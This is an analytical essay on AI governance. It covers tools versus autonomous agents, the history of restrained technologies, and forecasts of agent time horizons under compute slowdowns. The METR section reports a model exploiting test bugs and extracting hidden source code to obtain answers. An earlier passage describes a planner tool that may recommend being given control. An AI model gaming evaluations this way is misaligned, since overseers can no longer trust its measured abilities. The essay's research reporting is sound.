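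Gwern replies that people would rather be taken to their destination than given directions. A human overseer also limits speed. If the overseer accounts for half the delay in a trading system, a perfect algorithm can at most double its speed, and rivals without an overseer will win the trades. Eventually, human involvement may make the results worse. In "advanced chess", where people play with computer help, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves. Later they picked among the computer's suggestions, and from about 2007 human errors, some as trivial as a misplaced click, increasingly decided games. Gwern allows that law, or the fear of rare disasters, may slow the adoption of agents but expects the pressure towards them to continue.

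Aguirre agrees about the competitive pressure. In Keep the Future Human's *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?* he imagines a chief executive whose competitors all follow the advice of very capable AI. The advice keeps proving good, until the executive's job amounts to clicking "yes, go ahead". Aguirre sees this as a reason to prohibit the most capable autonomous systems, since he doesn't expect customers to refuse them.

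Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools. An agent can do whatever a tool does by taking no action except to answer, so the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool. It can be better where action helps, for instance by choosing which data to learn from, how long to think or which experiment to run next.

This part of the argument is weaker than it seems because it groups very different things together as agency. Many neural networks choose which parts of an image or sentence to concentrate on. This improves their answers without giving them a goal in the outside world, so developers can build it into a tool. Other useful actions do reach outside the model, such as running code, searching the web or doing an experiment, and a tool that couldn't do them would give worse answers to some questions. However, Scientist AI could propose an experiment for a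 person to carry out. That would be slower, so here too the disadvantage of keeping a tool is largely the human time it takes.

### What people have bought and used

The case for augmentation was stronger when Drago was writing. He called it "genuinely more economically useful today", and Barnett and colleagues agreed that AI would help workers before replacing them. Drago hoped that augmentative AI could keep people competitive "for a long time" by exploiting agents' weaknesses, but agents' scores on the Remote Labor Index have jumped since then, which suggests that much of that weakness is already gone.

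How people use AI depends on who is using it. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) found that about 49% of messages sent to the chatbot up to the middle of that year asked for information or advice, which is tool use, while 40% asked for a finished product such as a letter or a piece of code. Requests for information or advice were growing faster. Anthropic's Economic Index reported in September 2025 that, among companies that had connected Anthropic's models to their own software, 77% of sampled use handed over a task with little back-and-forth, compared with about half in Anthropic's chat application.

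Business adoption of agents has brought in revenue. Anthropic announced in December 2025 that Claude Code, its programming agent, had reached $1 billion in annualized revenue six months after its public release. OpenAI's heavy use of agents in its own research is another sign of demand, since the company could have chosen any alternative.

Governments are putting some money into alternatives to today's agents. According to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*, the two countries are giving LawZero 300 million Canadian dollars to hire researchers and secure computing power. Anthropic raised more than 300 times as much when it went public. In the example above, tools lagged by a factor of two, and research on them had to pay four times as much. Public support for alternatives is nowhere near that scale.

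This evidence covers what people bought when the law treated agents and other AI alike. Coal outsold solar power for decades before governments intervened, so agents' early lead doesn't prove that a push toward other AI would fail. But that lead is growing, and it makes such a push more expensive.

### How little separates them

Bengio and Drago's case depends on both a market for tools and tools improving without agents improving at the same rate. Most AI research doesn't improve tools separately, because the same language model can serve as a tool or an agent, depending on the software around it. The model's general abilities come mostly from learning to predict text, which is a tool-like task, and better training of this kind improves both uses.

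Suppose tools improve by 10% a year and four fifths of that progress carries over to agents, so that agents improve by 8% a year even though nobody works on them directly. Tools that start at half the productivity of agents would then take 38 years to catch up, instead of eight if no progress carried over. By then agents would be nearly nineteen times as productive as at the start, so a government that funded tools to avoid agents would have advanced agents as well.

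A strong tool is also easy to turn into an agent. Bengio and colleagues describe how a user could do this with Scientist AI by asking it what to do to reach a goal, carrying out the answer, reporting what happened, and asking again. A short program can run this loop. They propose that a second copy of the system check each question and answer, refusing the harmful ones, but add that technical measures won't be enough without laws and treaties. The 2026 paper likewise notes that its guarantees do not stop anyone from using the predictor inside an agent.

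Early attempts to turn a model into an agent show that running it in a loop was easier than making it accurate enough for long tasks. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and about two weeks later a programmer published Auto-GPT, which let the model set itself tasks and carry them out. It attracted enormous attention but worked badly, often repeating steps without making progress. If one wrong step ruins a task of fifty steps, a model that gets each step right 95% of the time finishes about 8% of tasks. At 99% it finishes 61%, and at 99.9% it finishes 95%. Today's agents also have special training for long tasks, which a pure tool would lack. But a tool accurate enough for people to prefer it to an agent would make few mistakes per step, so a simple loop around it would work much better than Auto-GPT did.

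*Tools want to become agents*, a short essay, adds that a tool may itself recommend being turned into an agent. If someone asks a very capable planner for the best way to reach a goal with the resources available, the planner is one of those resources, so the best plan may well include letting it take over. The system doesn't have to want anything for this to happen, because the advice could simply be correct.

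Narrow tools are hard to turn into general agents. A loop around AlphaFold can search for useful proteins, but it can't run a business or write an operating system, and a better protein model does little to improve general agents. Governments could spend heavily on such tools, as both Drago and Aguirre recommend, and get faster progress in medicine without much risk of speeding up the development of agents. But AlphaFold can't replace an office worker, so buyers would want agents as much as before. The conditions in the economic model therefore conflict, because the more of an agent's work a tool can do, the easier it is to turn that tool into an agent.

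Subsidies alone are therefore unlikely to keep developers building tools rather than autonomous agents. Aguirre's plan avoids this problem by banning the dangerous combination and capping compute, but it depends on the same inspections and agreements as a pause. Its advantage over a pause is offering governments something to gain while they wait.

Bengio's newer plan fits the economic model better. An honest agent and a present-day one would do the same jobs for the same customers, so they would be close substitutes. Progress that carries over would help here, since Bengio expects his system to use the same kinds of neural network as everyone else's and to differ only in data preparation and training objective. A modest push might then be enough to close the gap between the two. He also expects training to cost about the same. Nobody has shown that the honest agent would be as capable. Bengio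 told 80,000 Hours that LawZero still had to demonstrate this on small models. He also said that the full version would need about as much compute as the leading companies use, which a non-profit could not afford.

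## What the history of abandoned and restricted technologies shows

A pause, a treaty or a shift from AI agents to AI tools would require people to give up, at least for some years, something they expect to gain a lot from. Barnett and colleagues think societies manage this only where a good substitute exists or the payoff is slow. Past technologies offer a way to check this claim.

### How two research projects chose their cases

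Matthijs Maas, who studies the governance of AI, argued in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022) that restraint is more common than people remember. Maas had collected about 160 candidate cases for the project behind the essay. Some are technologies that came much later than they could have. People had been weaving for five thousand years when the flying shuttle appeared in 1733, and English investors stayed out of mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. Others are proposed projects that were later dropped. Edward Teller wanted a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima, and Soviet planners designed a national computer network, OGAS, which a committee cancelled.

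Maas says many of the cases need further analysis, and some look doubtful. The essay lists Project West Ford, an American plan to bounce radio signals off half a billion copper needles in orbit, as abandoned. But the needles worked after they were launched in 1963, and the military lost interest because communications satellites did the job better. The essay also attributes the decline of early electric cars to the more masculine image of petrol cars. Petrol cars also went further between refills, and from 1912 electric starters began to replace the hand crank.

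AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* applies a stricter test, counting only cases where someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back out of concern for harm to others. Researchers find candidates by brainstorming, asking around and reading, then investigate promising ones to work out how much value people gave up and why. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three finished investigations, all involving very large sums.

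Geoengineering, here meaning the scattering of particles in the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight and cool the planet, might be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century and cost perhaps a thousandth as much. Scientists and environmental groups blocked even small experiments, and opponents then cited the lack of evidence that it was safe. Human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine, have also been restricted. AI Impacts estimates that doing without them during the Covid-19 pandemic led to 100,000 to a million deaths. Ethics boards, which must approve this research, take the blame when a trial goes wrong and get little credit when one goes well.

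Rick Korzekwa drew lessons from all three in AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* He thinks the biggest reason to doubt those lessons is that it isn't clear who could have captured the value. Pfizer, for example, would not have earned a trillion dollars by selling its vaccine a month sooner. The cases therefore show that societies will forgo enormous benefits, which is weaker evidence than companies forgoing enormous profits would be. Korzekwa expected the value of AI to be easier to capture than that of nuclear power or geoengineering, and AI companies' sales since then support this.

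Both projects looked for cases of restraint, so they can show that people sometimes resist a tempting technology, and under what conditions, but not how often.

### Nuclear weapons

According to Maas, governments abandoned most of the roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they undertook or considered, but many of these were only considered. Bleek (2017), in *When Did (and Didn’t) States Proliferate?*, counted 31 countries that at least explored a programme, 17 that launched one and ten that acquired deliverable weapons. About two thirds of the countries that explored the idea never got a bomb, but most of those that launched a programme did. The seven that launched a programme without getting a bomb include some that other countries bombed or sanctioned into stopping. South Africa built six warheads and later dismantled them.

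Even so, restraint went further than most experts expected. In 1960 Denis Healey, later Britain's defence minister, wrote that no country able to make atomic weapons had yet resisted doing so. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might have them by the 1970s. A secret study behind that warning named eight countries that might get the bomb by 1973. Four of them eventually did (China, Israel, India and South Africa), while Sweden, Australia, Japan and Germany did not. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, although dozens have the money and skill to build them.

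Carl Robichaud, who directs grants on nuclear risk, gives four reasons why nuclear weapons haven't spread to more countries in Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation*. Each superpower protected allies that went without the bomb. After India's first test, in 1974, exporting countries tightened their control over materials and equipment. Governments that cheated risked sanctions or air strikes, such as Israel's attacks on reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007. Most governments also came to see little value in owning nuclear weapons and accepted a norm against acquiring them, which Robichaud suspects mattered most.

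The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which bars most members from acquiring nuclear weapons, was weak at first. China and France declined to join. Inspectors checked only the sites and materials that governments declared, and did not discover Iraq's secret programme until around the 1991 Gulf War. CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* reviews the arguments about whether the treaty explains why countries held back. Some restraint clearly had other causes, since Brazil and Argentina abandoned their programmes before accepting binding limits, according to NTI's *Overview of the Nuclear Disarmament Resource Collection*.

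Early efforts to control nuclear weapons did not stop the United States and the Soviet Union from building large arsenals. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Several of them describe a short period after the Second World War when officials seriously discussed handing all dangerous nuclear work to an international body. The American proposal, the Baruch Plan, failed. One explanation Hatz reports is that the Soviet Union saw it as an attempt to lock in American dominance. Secrecy also failed. In 1949 an American intelligence report gave 1950 as the earliest possible date for a Soviet bomb, and the Soviet Union tested one within months of the report. When the Cold War ended, the two superpowers had 57,000 nuclear weapons between them.

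The nuclear record therefore gives reason to hope that few countries will build a dangerous technology, but not that none will. Korzekwa notes that the danger from older technologies mostly grew with the number of units built, whereas a single powerful AI system might endanger the whole world. If so, it would not be enough for all but nine countries to hold back, as they have with nuclear weapons.

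### Seven other cases

*Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* points out that most people in 1978 would have been astonished to hear that the United States would build no new nuclear power stations until 2023. Companies did finish reactors they had already begun. AI Impacts estimates that safety regulation raised construction costs tenfold. Because companies built fewer reactors, they also stopped learning how to build them cheaply, so the restriction reinforced itself. France kept building reactors. The restraint has begun to weaken as demand for electricity grows. In 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy power for its data centres from a closed reactor at Three Mile Island that the owner plans to restart.

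Scientists cloned a sheep in 1996, but nobody is known to have cloned a person. Germline editing changes genes that a child will pass on. *CRISPR-GPT for Agentic Automation of Gene-editing Experiments* (2024) describes it as illegal in the United States and many other countries. More precisely, Congress stops the American drug regulator from considering any application to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo, while privately funded laboratory work remains legal. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders date restraint on germline editing from about 2017. The one known breach became public in 2018, when the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genomes he had edited. A Chinese court later sentenced him to three years in prison. Parents who want to avoid passing on a disease can usually have their embryos screened instead, so few had a strong reason to follow him.

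Biological weapons show that states can largely refrain from using a technology while continuing to develop it. Japan spread plague in Chinese cities during the Second World War, and states have hardly used such weapons since. The United States gave up its programme in 1969. President Nixon's advisers doubted that germ weapons added much to a nuclear arsenal and feared that they would give poorer countries a cheap means of mass killing. A 1972 treaty banned the weapons but did not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its programme, which employed tens of thousands of people. Russia admitted the programme's existence only in 1992.

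Scientists themselves began the regulation of recombinant DNA, which is DNA spliced together from different organisms. In 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues to postpone the riskiest experiments. The following February, scientists meeting at Asilomar in California agreed to proceed, with stricter precautions for more dangerous experiments. The American government issued guidelines based on this agreement in July 1976. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) presents the episode as proof that controls need not hold science back, and quotes Berg's 2008 statement that countless experiments since then had caused no reported incident. But the pause lasted less than two years, and *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models* (2023) compares this "short-lived moratorium" to recent proposals about AI. The pause also came before anyone had much to sell. Genentech,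 the first big company to use the technique, started in 1976, and its first drug, insulin made by bacteria, went on sale six years later.

Supersonic airliners roughly halved the time it took to cross the Atlantic. Congress stopped funding an American one in 1971, and in 1973 the US aviation regulator banned civil aircraft from breaking the sound barrier over land. The ban stood until June 2025, when President Trump ordered the regulator to lift it. Concorde could still fly supersonically over the ocean, and did so from 1976 to 2003, but only British Airways and Air France ever operated it on regular services. Fuel was expensive and the aircraft carried only about 100 passengers, so airlines might well have given up on supersonic travel even without a ban.

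Governments tried harder in the last two cases and failed. Britain restricted exports of textile machinery from 1774 to 1843, and for much of that time also forbade skilled workers to emigrate. Samuel Slater, a mill apprentice, memorized the designs, left in 1789, and had cotton-spinning machines running in Rhode Island by the end of 1790. Two centuries later the American government classed strong encryption software as a weapon and restricted its export. In 1993 it also proposed the Clipper Chip, which would have encrypted telephone calls but let officials obtain the keys. Barnett and colleagues write that these efforts included prosecuting developers and collapsed within five years. The best-known target, the programmer Phil Zimmermann, was under criminal investigation for three years but never faced charges. His supporters got around the export rules by printing the program's source code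 as a book, which people abroad could legally buy and scan. The Clipper Chip had failed by 1996, but the government did not lift most of the export rules until 2000.

### Testing the determinist rule

The eight cases compare as follows, although the entries on size and speed are rough judgements.

| Technology | Advantage | Substitutes | Checking compliance | Who decided | How long restraint lasted |
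|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Very large, within years | An ally's protection, for some | Moderate: bomb fuel needs special plants | Each government, under superpower pressure | Since the 1960s for most states; never for the first builders |
| US nuclear power | Moderate, over decades | Coal and gas | Easy | Regulators and politicians, after public opposition | About 1978 to 2012 for new projects |
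| Human cloning, germline editing | Small so far, over generations | Fertility treatment, embryo screening | Hard | Lawmakers and scientists | Since the 1990s for cloning; one known breach for editing |
| Biological weapons | Uncertain, quick in a war | Nuclear and conventional weapons | Hard | Governments, by treaty | Since the 1940s for use, with few exceptions; the Soviet Union went on developing them |
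| Recombinant DNA | Large, but years away | None close | Fairly easy: few laboratories | Scientists, then government | Under two years, then rules |
| Supersonic airliners | Moderate, immediate | Ordinary jets | Easy: people hear the boom | Congress and a regulator | 1973 to 2025 over American land |
| Encryption | Large, immediate | None close | Very hard | One government | Leaked from the start; mostly over by 2000 |
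| Textile machinery | Large, within years | Hand labour, at much higher cost | Hard | One government | 1774 to 1843 in law; broken by 1790 |

Seven of the eight cases fit the rule that Barnett and colleagues propose. Encryption and textile machinery offered a large, quick advantage that nothing else matched, and people got around the restrictions. Nuclear power, biological weapons and supersonic airliners all had substitutes. Cloning and germline editing would bring benefits slowly, if at all, and the biologists at Asilomar lifted their pause before commercial money arrived.

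The history of nuclear weapons is hard to reconcile with technological determinism. Few technologies have offered a larger advantage, yet most governments that considered building them decided against it. A determinist can reply that American protection was a substitute for having a bomb, which is plausible for Germany and Japan. It is less plausible for Sweden, which was neutral throughout the Cold War, or for South Africa, which gave up weapons it already had. Even where the reply works, the superpowers created that substitute deliberately because they wanted fewer nuclear states, so how tempting a technology is depends partly on policy.

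The rule is also easy to stretch, because a determinist can nearly always find a substitute after the event or decide that the advantage was not overwhelming. Coal counts as a substitute for nuclear power only if one ignores the thousands of people who die each year because countries burn it instead. Challenge trials are a harder case, since getting a vaccine a month earlier in a pandemic is a huge and immediate benefit with no obvious substitute. The rule still holds if it applies only to benefits that the people making the decision can keep for themselves, which seems a fair reading because Barnett and colleagues write of advantages to "those who adopt" a technology.

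Two other explanations fit the table about as well. One is that restraint lasts where people can check it. Reactors and sonic booms are much harder to hide than software or what a mechanic remembers. This explains the restraint on nuclear weapons, because making bomb fuel requires large plants. It also explains the Soviet germ programme, which is puzzling if restraint depends on having substitutes, since the Soviet Union already had nuclear weapons. It explains the restraint on cloning less well, because a private clinic could attempt cloning in secret. The other is that in both outright failures, a single government tried to deny others a technology that its own people went on using. The early American attempt to keep the atomic bomb secret failed in the same way. American restrictions on selling chips to China also follow this pattern, but a joint pause would not.

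Eight cases are too few to separate these explanations, and each explanation implies something different about AI. If substitutes and slow payoffs matter most, the prospects for restraint are poor, because the payoff from agents is large, quick and easy to capture, and tools can only partly replace them. If checking matters most, the prospects are mixed. Inspectors could find the largest training sites, but Robichaud and AI Impacts both doubt that they could easily tell what the computers inside were doing. If restrictions fail because they are one-sided, success depends almost entirely on whether America and China both take part.

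Maas gives further reasons for caution about AI. Projects that one country dropped on its own tended to need years of work with an uncertain payoff and no products to sell along the way, to belong to a single institution, or to repel the public. By contrast, a dozen AI developers compete, and they sell every generation of their models. Maas concludes that the history should make people less pessimistic about restraint but doesn't provide a blueprint for it.

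### AI's own interruptions

Funding for AI research has collapsed twice, in periods known as AI winters. In 1972 Britain's Science Research Council asked James Lighthill, a Cambridge applied mathematician, to assess the field. His 1973 report argued that AI had fallen far short of its promises. Programs that solved toy problems failed on real ones because the number of possibilities to search grew explosively. The council then ended most of its support, leaving AI research at only a few universities. In the United States, a 1969 law had required the Defense Department to fund only research with a direct military use. By the mid-1970s its research agency, DARPA, had also cut its grants for open-ended AI work.

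British funding returned in 1983 with the Alvey programme for advanced computing, the government's response to Japan's national project to build intelligent computers. Fear of Japan's project also helped launch DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative, which began that year and spent about $1 billion over ten years. It aimed to build a self-driving vehicle, an electronic assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help commanders manage a battle. The machines did not become as intelligent as its planners had hoped, new managers preferred to spend on faster computers, and DARPA closed the programme in the early 1990s. Maas writes that the money went to applied computing, such as modelling nuclear explosions. DARPA returned to self-driving vehicles in 2004 with a race across the Mojave Desert, and five vehicles finished the following year's race.

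Each AI winter lasted about a decade. *Technological Temptations* (2023) treats the first as a temptation that people declined to pursue, and Maas lists the end of Strategic Computing among cases of restraint. Both classifications seem generous, because the funders stopped paying when they thought the research was failing, and nobody turned down a working technology out of caution. AI Impacts lists AI winters separately from resisted temptations, among other occasions when people failed to pursue a technology that would have been worth pursuing.

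The winters may still have changed AI's course. For decades most money and attention went to programs that followed explicit rules for handling symbols, rather than to neural networks, which learn from examples. Maas suggests that this early choice may have delayed neural networks by decades. They took over in the 2010s, largely because graphics chips designed for video games turned out to suit them. If that account is right, a field can neglect one kind of AI for a generation without anybody banning it, until suitable hardware becomes available. Dafoe's point about the price of computing counts against this account, since more money for neural networks in the 1970s would probably have achieved little.

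AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* looks for technologies that caught up quickly after a pause, and counts only pauses with an outside cause such as regulation or war. The AI winters mostly don't meet this criterion, because difficulties in the research itself helped cause them. They are therefore a poor guide to what would happen after governments paused a field that was doing well.

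Most of the conditions that caused the AI winters are gone. In 1973 a few public agencies paid for most research, so one critical report could do great damage. Today private companies pay for most of it and have paying customers. Agents also do work that Lighthill would have called out of reach. But spending still depends on promises about the future. Funders in the 1970s and 1980s lost patience when results fell short of what researchers had promised, and investors could do the same even with a technology that works, if it earned much less than they had spent on it.

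### What such histories leave out

The historical record underreports restraint. People remember the weapons that countries built and the treaties that failed, but technologies that nobody built leave little or no record. When historians do find one, they may assume that it would never have worked. Maas thinks people therefore underestimate how common restraint is. That is probably right, but nobody can say by how much, and many of the missing cases would be bad ideas that engineers sensibly dropped rather than cases of restraint.

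Causes are hard to separate even in well-documented cases. Nuclear power in America suffered from public fear, regulation, high interest rates and cheap coal at about the same time. Concorde faced both the ban on supersonic flight over land and the price of oil. Historians cannot test what would have happened without one of these causes, so which one to stress is a matter of judgment.

Readers tend to choose the interpretation that suits what they already believe about history. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that experts' disagreements about whether AI will transform society rest mostly on such beliefs and only partly on technical knowledge. The inventor Ray Kurzweil based his forecast of ever faster progress largely on data gathered by another forecaster, Theodore Modis, who thinks the same data show growth that will level off. Modis's method has limits too.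 In 2005 it led him to expect that internet use in America would settle at around 72% of people, but the share has since passed 90%.

The problem Fisher and Severini describe also applies to abandoned technologies, though they do not discuss them. Someone who believes that competition decides everything can point out that nuclear weapons exist, while someone who believes that countries have a choice can point out that 22 of the 31 countries that explored building them do not have them today. Both observations are correct, and more cases would not settle the disagreement until the two sides agreed on what counts as giving up a technology.

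Beliefs about inevitability can also affect what happens. Fisher and Severini argue that if AGI does become inevitable, it will be in large part because enough powerful competitors believed it was and raced to be first. The historians Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen write more generally that technology may not drive history, but influential people's belief that it does "has real consequences", a line that opens Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026).

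The belief that a technology will inevitably spread can also lead governments to try to stop it, as it did with nuclear weapons. Most forecasts between 1949 and 1964 treated the spread of the bomb as inevitable. Kennedy and his successors took these forecasts seriously, and within two years of Kennedy's warning about proliferation, the United States and the Soviet Union had begun negotiating in earnest to prevent it.

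## How far a loss of computing power or money would delay agents

The AI winters began when funders stopped paying. Today a war over Taiwan could cut off developers' supply of chips, and a financial crash could leave them without the money to buy any. Either would slow the development of agents, and researchers have tried to estimate by how much.

### Measuring agents by the length of their tasks

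METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI models, publishes the most widely used measure of what agents can do, called the time horizon. It is the length of task an agent can complete at a stated success rate, where length means the time a skilled person needs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do a set of self-contained tasks and records how long they take. It then runs each agent on each task six times and fits a curve showing how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it crosses 80%.

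An agent with an eight-hour horizon can't necessarily do a day of somebody's job. METR compares its eight-hour tasks to what a new hire or freelancer who doesn't know the project or the people involved could do in eight hours. Automatic tests can also score these tasks, but not most work.

The longest time horizon METR has published is for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, from April 2026. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which is based on METR's data file as of October 2026, that horizon was about 17.4 hours at a 50% success rate and 3.1 hours at 80%. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a horizon of a little over two hours at 50%. METR (2026) estimates that the horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and the start of 2026. Since 2023 it has doubled about every 129 days (95% confidence interval 104 to 158 days).

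These measurements have become unreliable because the tasks are too short. Only five of the 228 take a person 16 hours or more, so the interval for Mythos Preview runs from 8.5 to 55 hours. The results also depend on how METR treats cheating. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model exploited bugs in the tests and, in one task, extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. Its horizon was 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours if METR discards those runs, and over 270 hours if cheating counts as success. METR considers none of these measurements robust, and it has published no horizons for the stronger models that came later.

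### Why the horizon might grow with compute

In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) estimated how the time horizon would change if compute grew more slowly.

They start by assuming that an agent's horizon, *Y*, depends on the compute used to train it, *C*, multiplied by a number, *A*, for how efficiently the training algorithms use that compute:

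*Y* = *F*(*A* × *C*)

Next, they assume that algorithms improve because researchers run experiments, which use compute of their own, *E*:

d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*^(1−β) × *E*^λ

Here λ measures how much extra experimental compute speeds up discovery, and β measures how much harder new ideas are to find once people have found the easy ones.

If experimental compute grows at a steady rate, growth in algorithmic efficiency settles at λ/β times that rate. If efficiency grew any faster, ideas would get harder to find more quickly than the extra compute could make up for, and progress would slow.

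Finally, they note that compute and the time horizon both grew at roughly constant rates from 2019 to 2025. In their model that is possible only if every 1% increase in *A* × *C* lengthened the horizon by the same percentage, γ, throughout the period. If training and experimental compute grow together, it follows that

growth rate of horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth rate of compute.

If the growth rate of compute halves, the growth rate of the horizon halves too. Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at about 0.45, and an earlier estimate of λ/β for OpenAI is about 0.95. With these values, the horizon should grow at 0.89 times the rate of compute. OpenAI's models and spending between 2018 and 2025 fit this well.

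Any two quantities that grow steadily will look related, so Whitfill and colleagues also tested whether γ is constant. They compared models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, because models in the same family share algorithms but differ in training compute. If γ is constant, plotting the horizon against training compute on logarithmic axes should give each family a straight line with the same slope. A single slope explained 91% of the variation within the families, over about four orders of magnitude of compute. This rose to 95% after a correction for the Llama models, which were all trained on the same amount of text regardless of size.

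The test has several weaknesses. It covers only two model families. Whitfill and colleagues estimated most of the horizons from scores on other benchmarks, and measured the Llama models directly but less carefully than METR usually does. The line also flattens towards the top, which may mean that extra compute is becoming less useful. Most importantly, the test concerns only training compute. The whole forecast relies on the assumption that algorithmic progress depends on experimental compute, and the test provides no evidence for that.

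Whitfill and colleagues used their model to project dates from OpenAI's spending plans up to 2030, as the press reported them in September 2025. Under those plans, the company's compute keeps close to its past trend until about 2028 and then grows more slowly. Agents would complete one-month tasks at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, they would do so seven years later than the trend suggests. The delay is longer for harder milestones because more of the progress towards them has to happen after the slowdown starts. If extra compute is becoming less useful, the delays would be longer still, with one-week tasks arriving seven years late instead of two.

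### From a day's work to a month's

An agent that can complete tasks lasting a working day (8 hours) would need about 4.4 doublings in task length to reach tasks lasting a working month (about 167 hours). At seven months per doubling, that would take 31 months. If compute growth halved, each doubling would take 14 months, and the total would be 61 months.

| Starting point | Doublings to 167 hours | On trend | If compute growth halves |
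|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours, doubling every 7 months | 4.4 | 31 months | 61 months |
| 8 hours, doubling every 129 days | 4.4 | 19 months | 37 months |
| Mythos Preview at 50% (17.4 hours), doubling every 129 days | 3.3 | 14 months | 28 months |
| Mythos Preview at 80% (3.1 hours), doubling every 129 days | 5.8 | 24 months | 49 months |

On the trend as of April 2026, agents would be able to complete month-long tasks at 50% reliability around June 2027. If compute growth had halved that April, they would get there in the summer of 2028. At 80% reliability, the dates are spring 2028 and spring 2030. In this model, halving compute growth always doubles the remaining time. A financial crash that halved it would therefore have delayed agents by two and a half years on the 2025 figures, but would delay them by 14 months now, because agents are closer to month-long tasks and are improving faster.

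The faster pace is also a reason to doubt the model. If the horizon now doubles every four months instead of every seven, then under the model compute growth must have sped up by about two thirds, and there is little sign of that. The pace may have risen because developers put much more of their compute into reinforcement learning, which started from a small base and could grow very quickly for a few years. The pace might then fall back to seven months per doubling without any crash. Alternatively, AI may have started to speed up AI research, in which case compute matters less than the model implies.

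### Whether AI researchers can replace compute

Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that their model rules out a software-only acceleration, in which AI systems improve their own algorithms fast enough to speed up progress without more chips. The argument for expecting one is that human researchers are scarce and take decades to train, but a company can run as many copies of an AI researcher as its chips allow. If the copies find better algorithms, the next model is a better researcher and needs less computing power, so the company can run more and better researchers on the same chips.

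Whether this loop keeps accelerating depends on how much each improvement contributes to the next. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, express this as three numbers that must multiply to more than one:

- *The return to research.* This is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Both have roughly tripled each year, so it is about 1.
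- *The effect of better algorithms on capability.* They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Multiplying algorithmic efficiency by 2.7 adds about 6.5 points.
- *The effect of capability on research.* This is the proportional increase in research effort from one more point on the index, and it is the least certain of the three.

For the product to exceed one, each extra point must raise research effort by about 15%. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each point has raised it by about 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model Anthropic released alongside its first coding agent in February 2025. In a survey, Anthropic's engineers thought AI had made them four times as productive, which works out to about 9% a point, compounded over the 16 points. Engineers probably overestimate their gains,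 so the true figure may be lower.

But the 9% is an average over a period in which AI's usefulness to researchers rose steeply. A controlled trial in early 2025 found that AI tools slowed experienced programmers down. If the whole fourfold gain came from the last eight of those 16 points, each of the eight was worth 19%, which is above the threshold. If the true gain was only twofold, each was worth 9%. The answer therefore depends on the size of the gain, which nobody has measured well.

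Other evidence from 2026 suggests that AI's contribution is large and growing. When Anthropic compared its models' choices of what to do next in research with those of its human researchers, Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time, up from 50% for the models of 2025. OpenAI said that the share of its research compute spent on running coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. Anthropic's staff merge eight times as much code a day as they did before AI. METR's Thomas Kwa argues that, under standard economic assumptions, the increase means individual researchers are more than twice as productive, though some colleagues disagree. If a researcher used to spend half the day coding, and every result needed a fixed amount of code, instant coding could at most double both the researcher's output and the amount of code. An eightfold rise therefore implies that researchers found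 uses for a lot of extra code, unless much of it is waste.

The main evidence against a software-only acceleration is that AI research relies on experiments, which need computing power. OpenAI used about 90% of its research compute in 2024 on experiments and only 10% on final training runs, according to an estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues. A thousand brilliant researchers may not get much further than a hundred if they have to share the same chips. Progress also seems to have depended on scale, since algorithmic improvements have helped large training runs more than small ones. Agents may use up the easy improvements quickly, and they may get better at tasks with a clear score, such as making code run faster, without getting better at coming up with the most important ideas.

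Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure directly whether research labour can replace compute, but their results were inconclusive. They fitted two versions of an economic model to data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Labour and compute were substitutes in one version but complements in the other, which took into account that experiments must grow along with the largest models. The data also end before agents did much research.

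Parker Whitfill, who worked on both the compute-slowdown model and the paper on self-improvement, does not treat the model as settled. Whitfill and Cunningham (2026) list the bottlenecks that could make an acceleration fade, but they don't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming and "cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration in capabilities".

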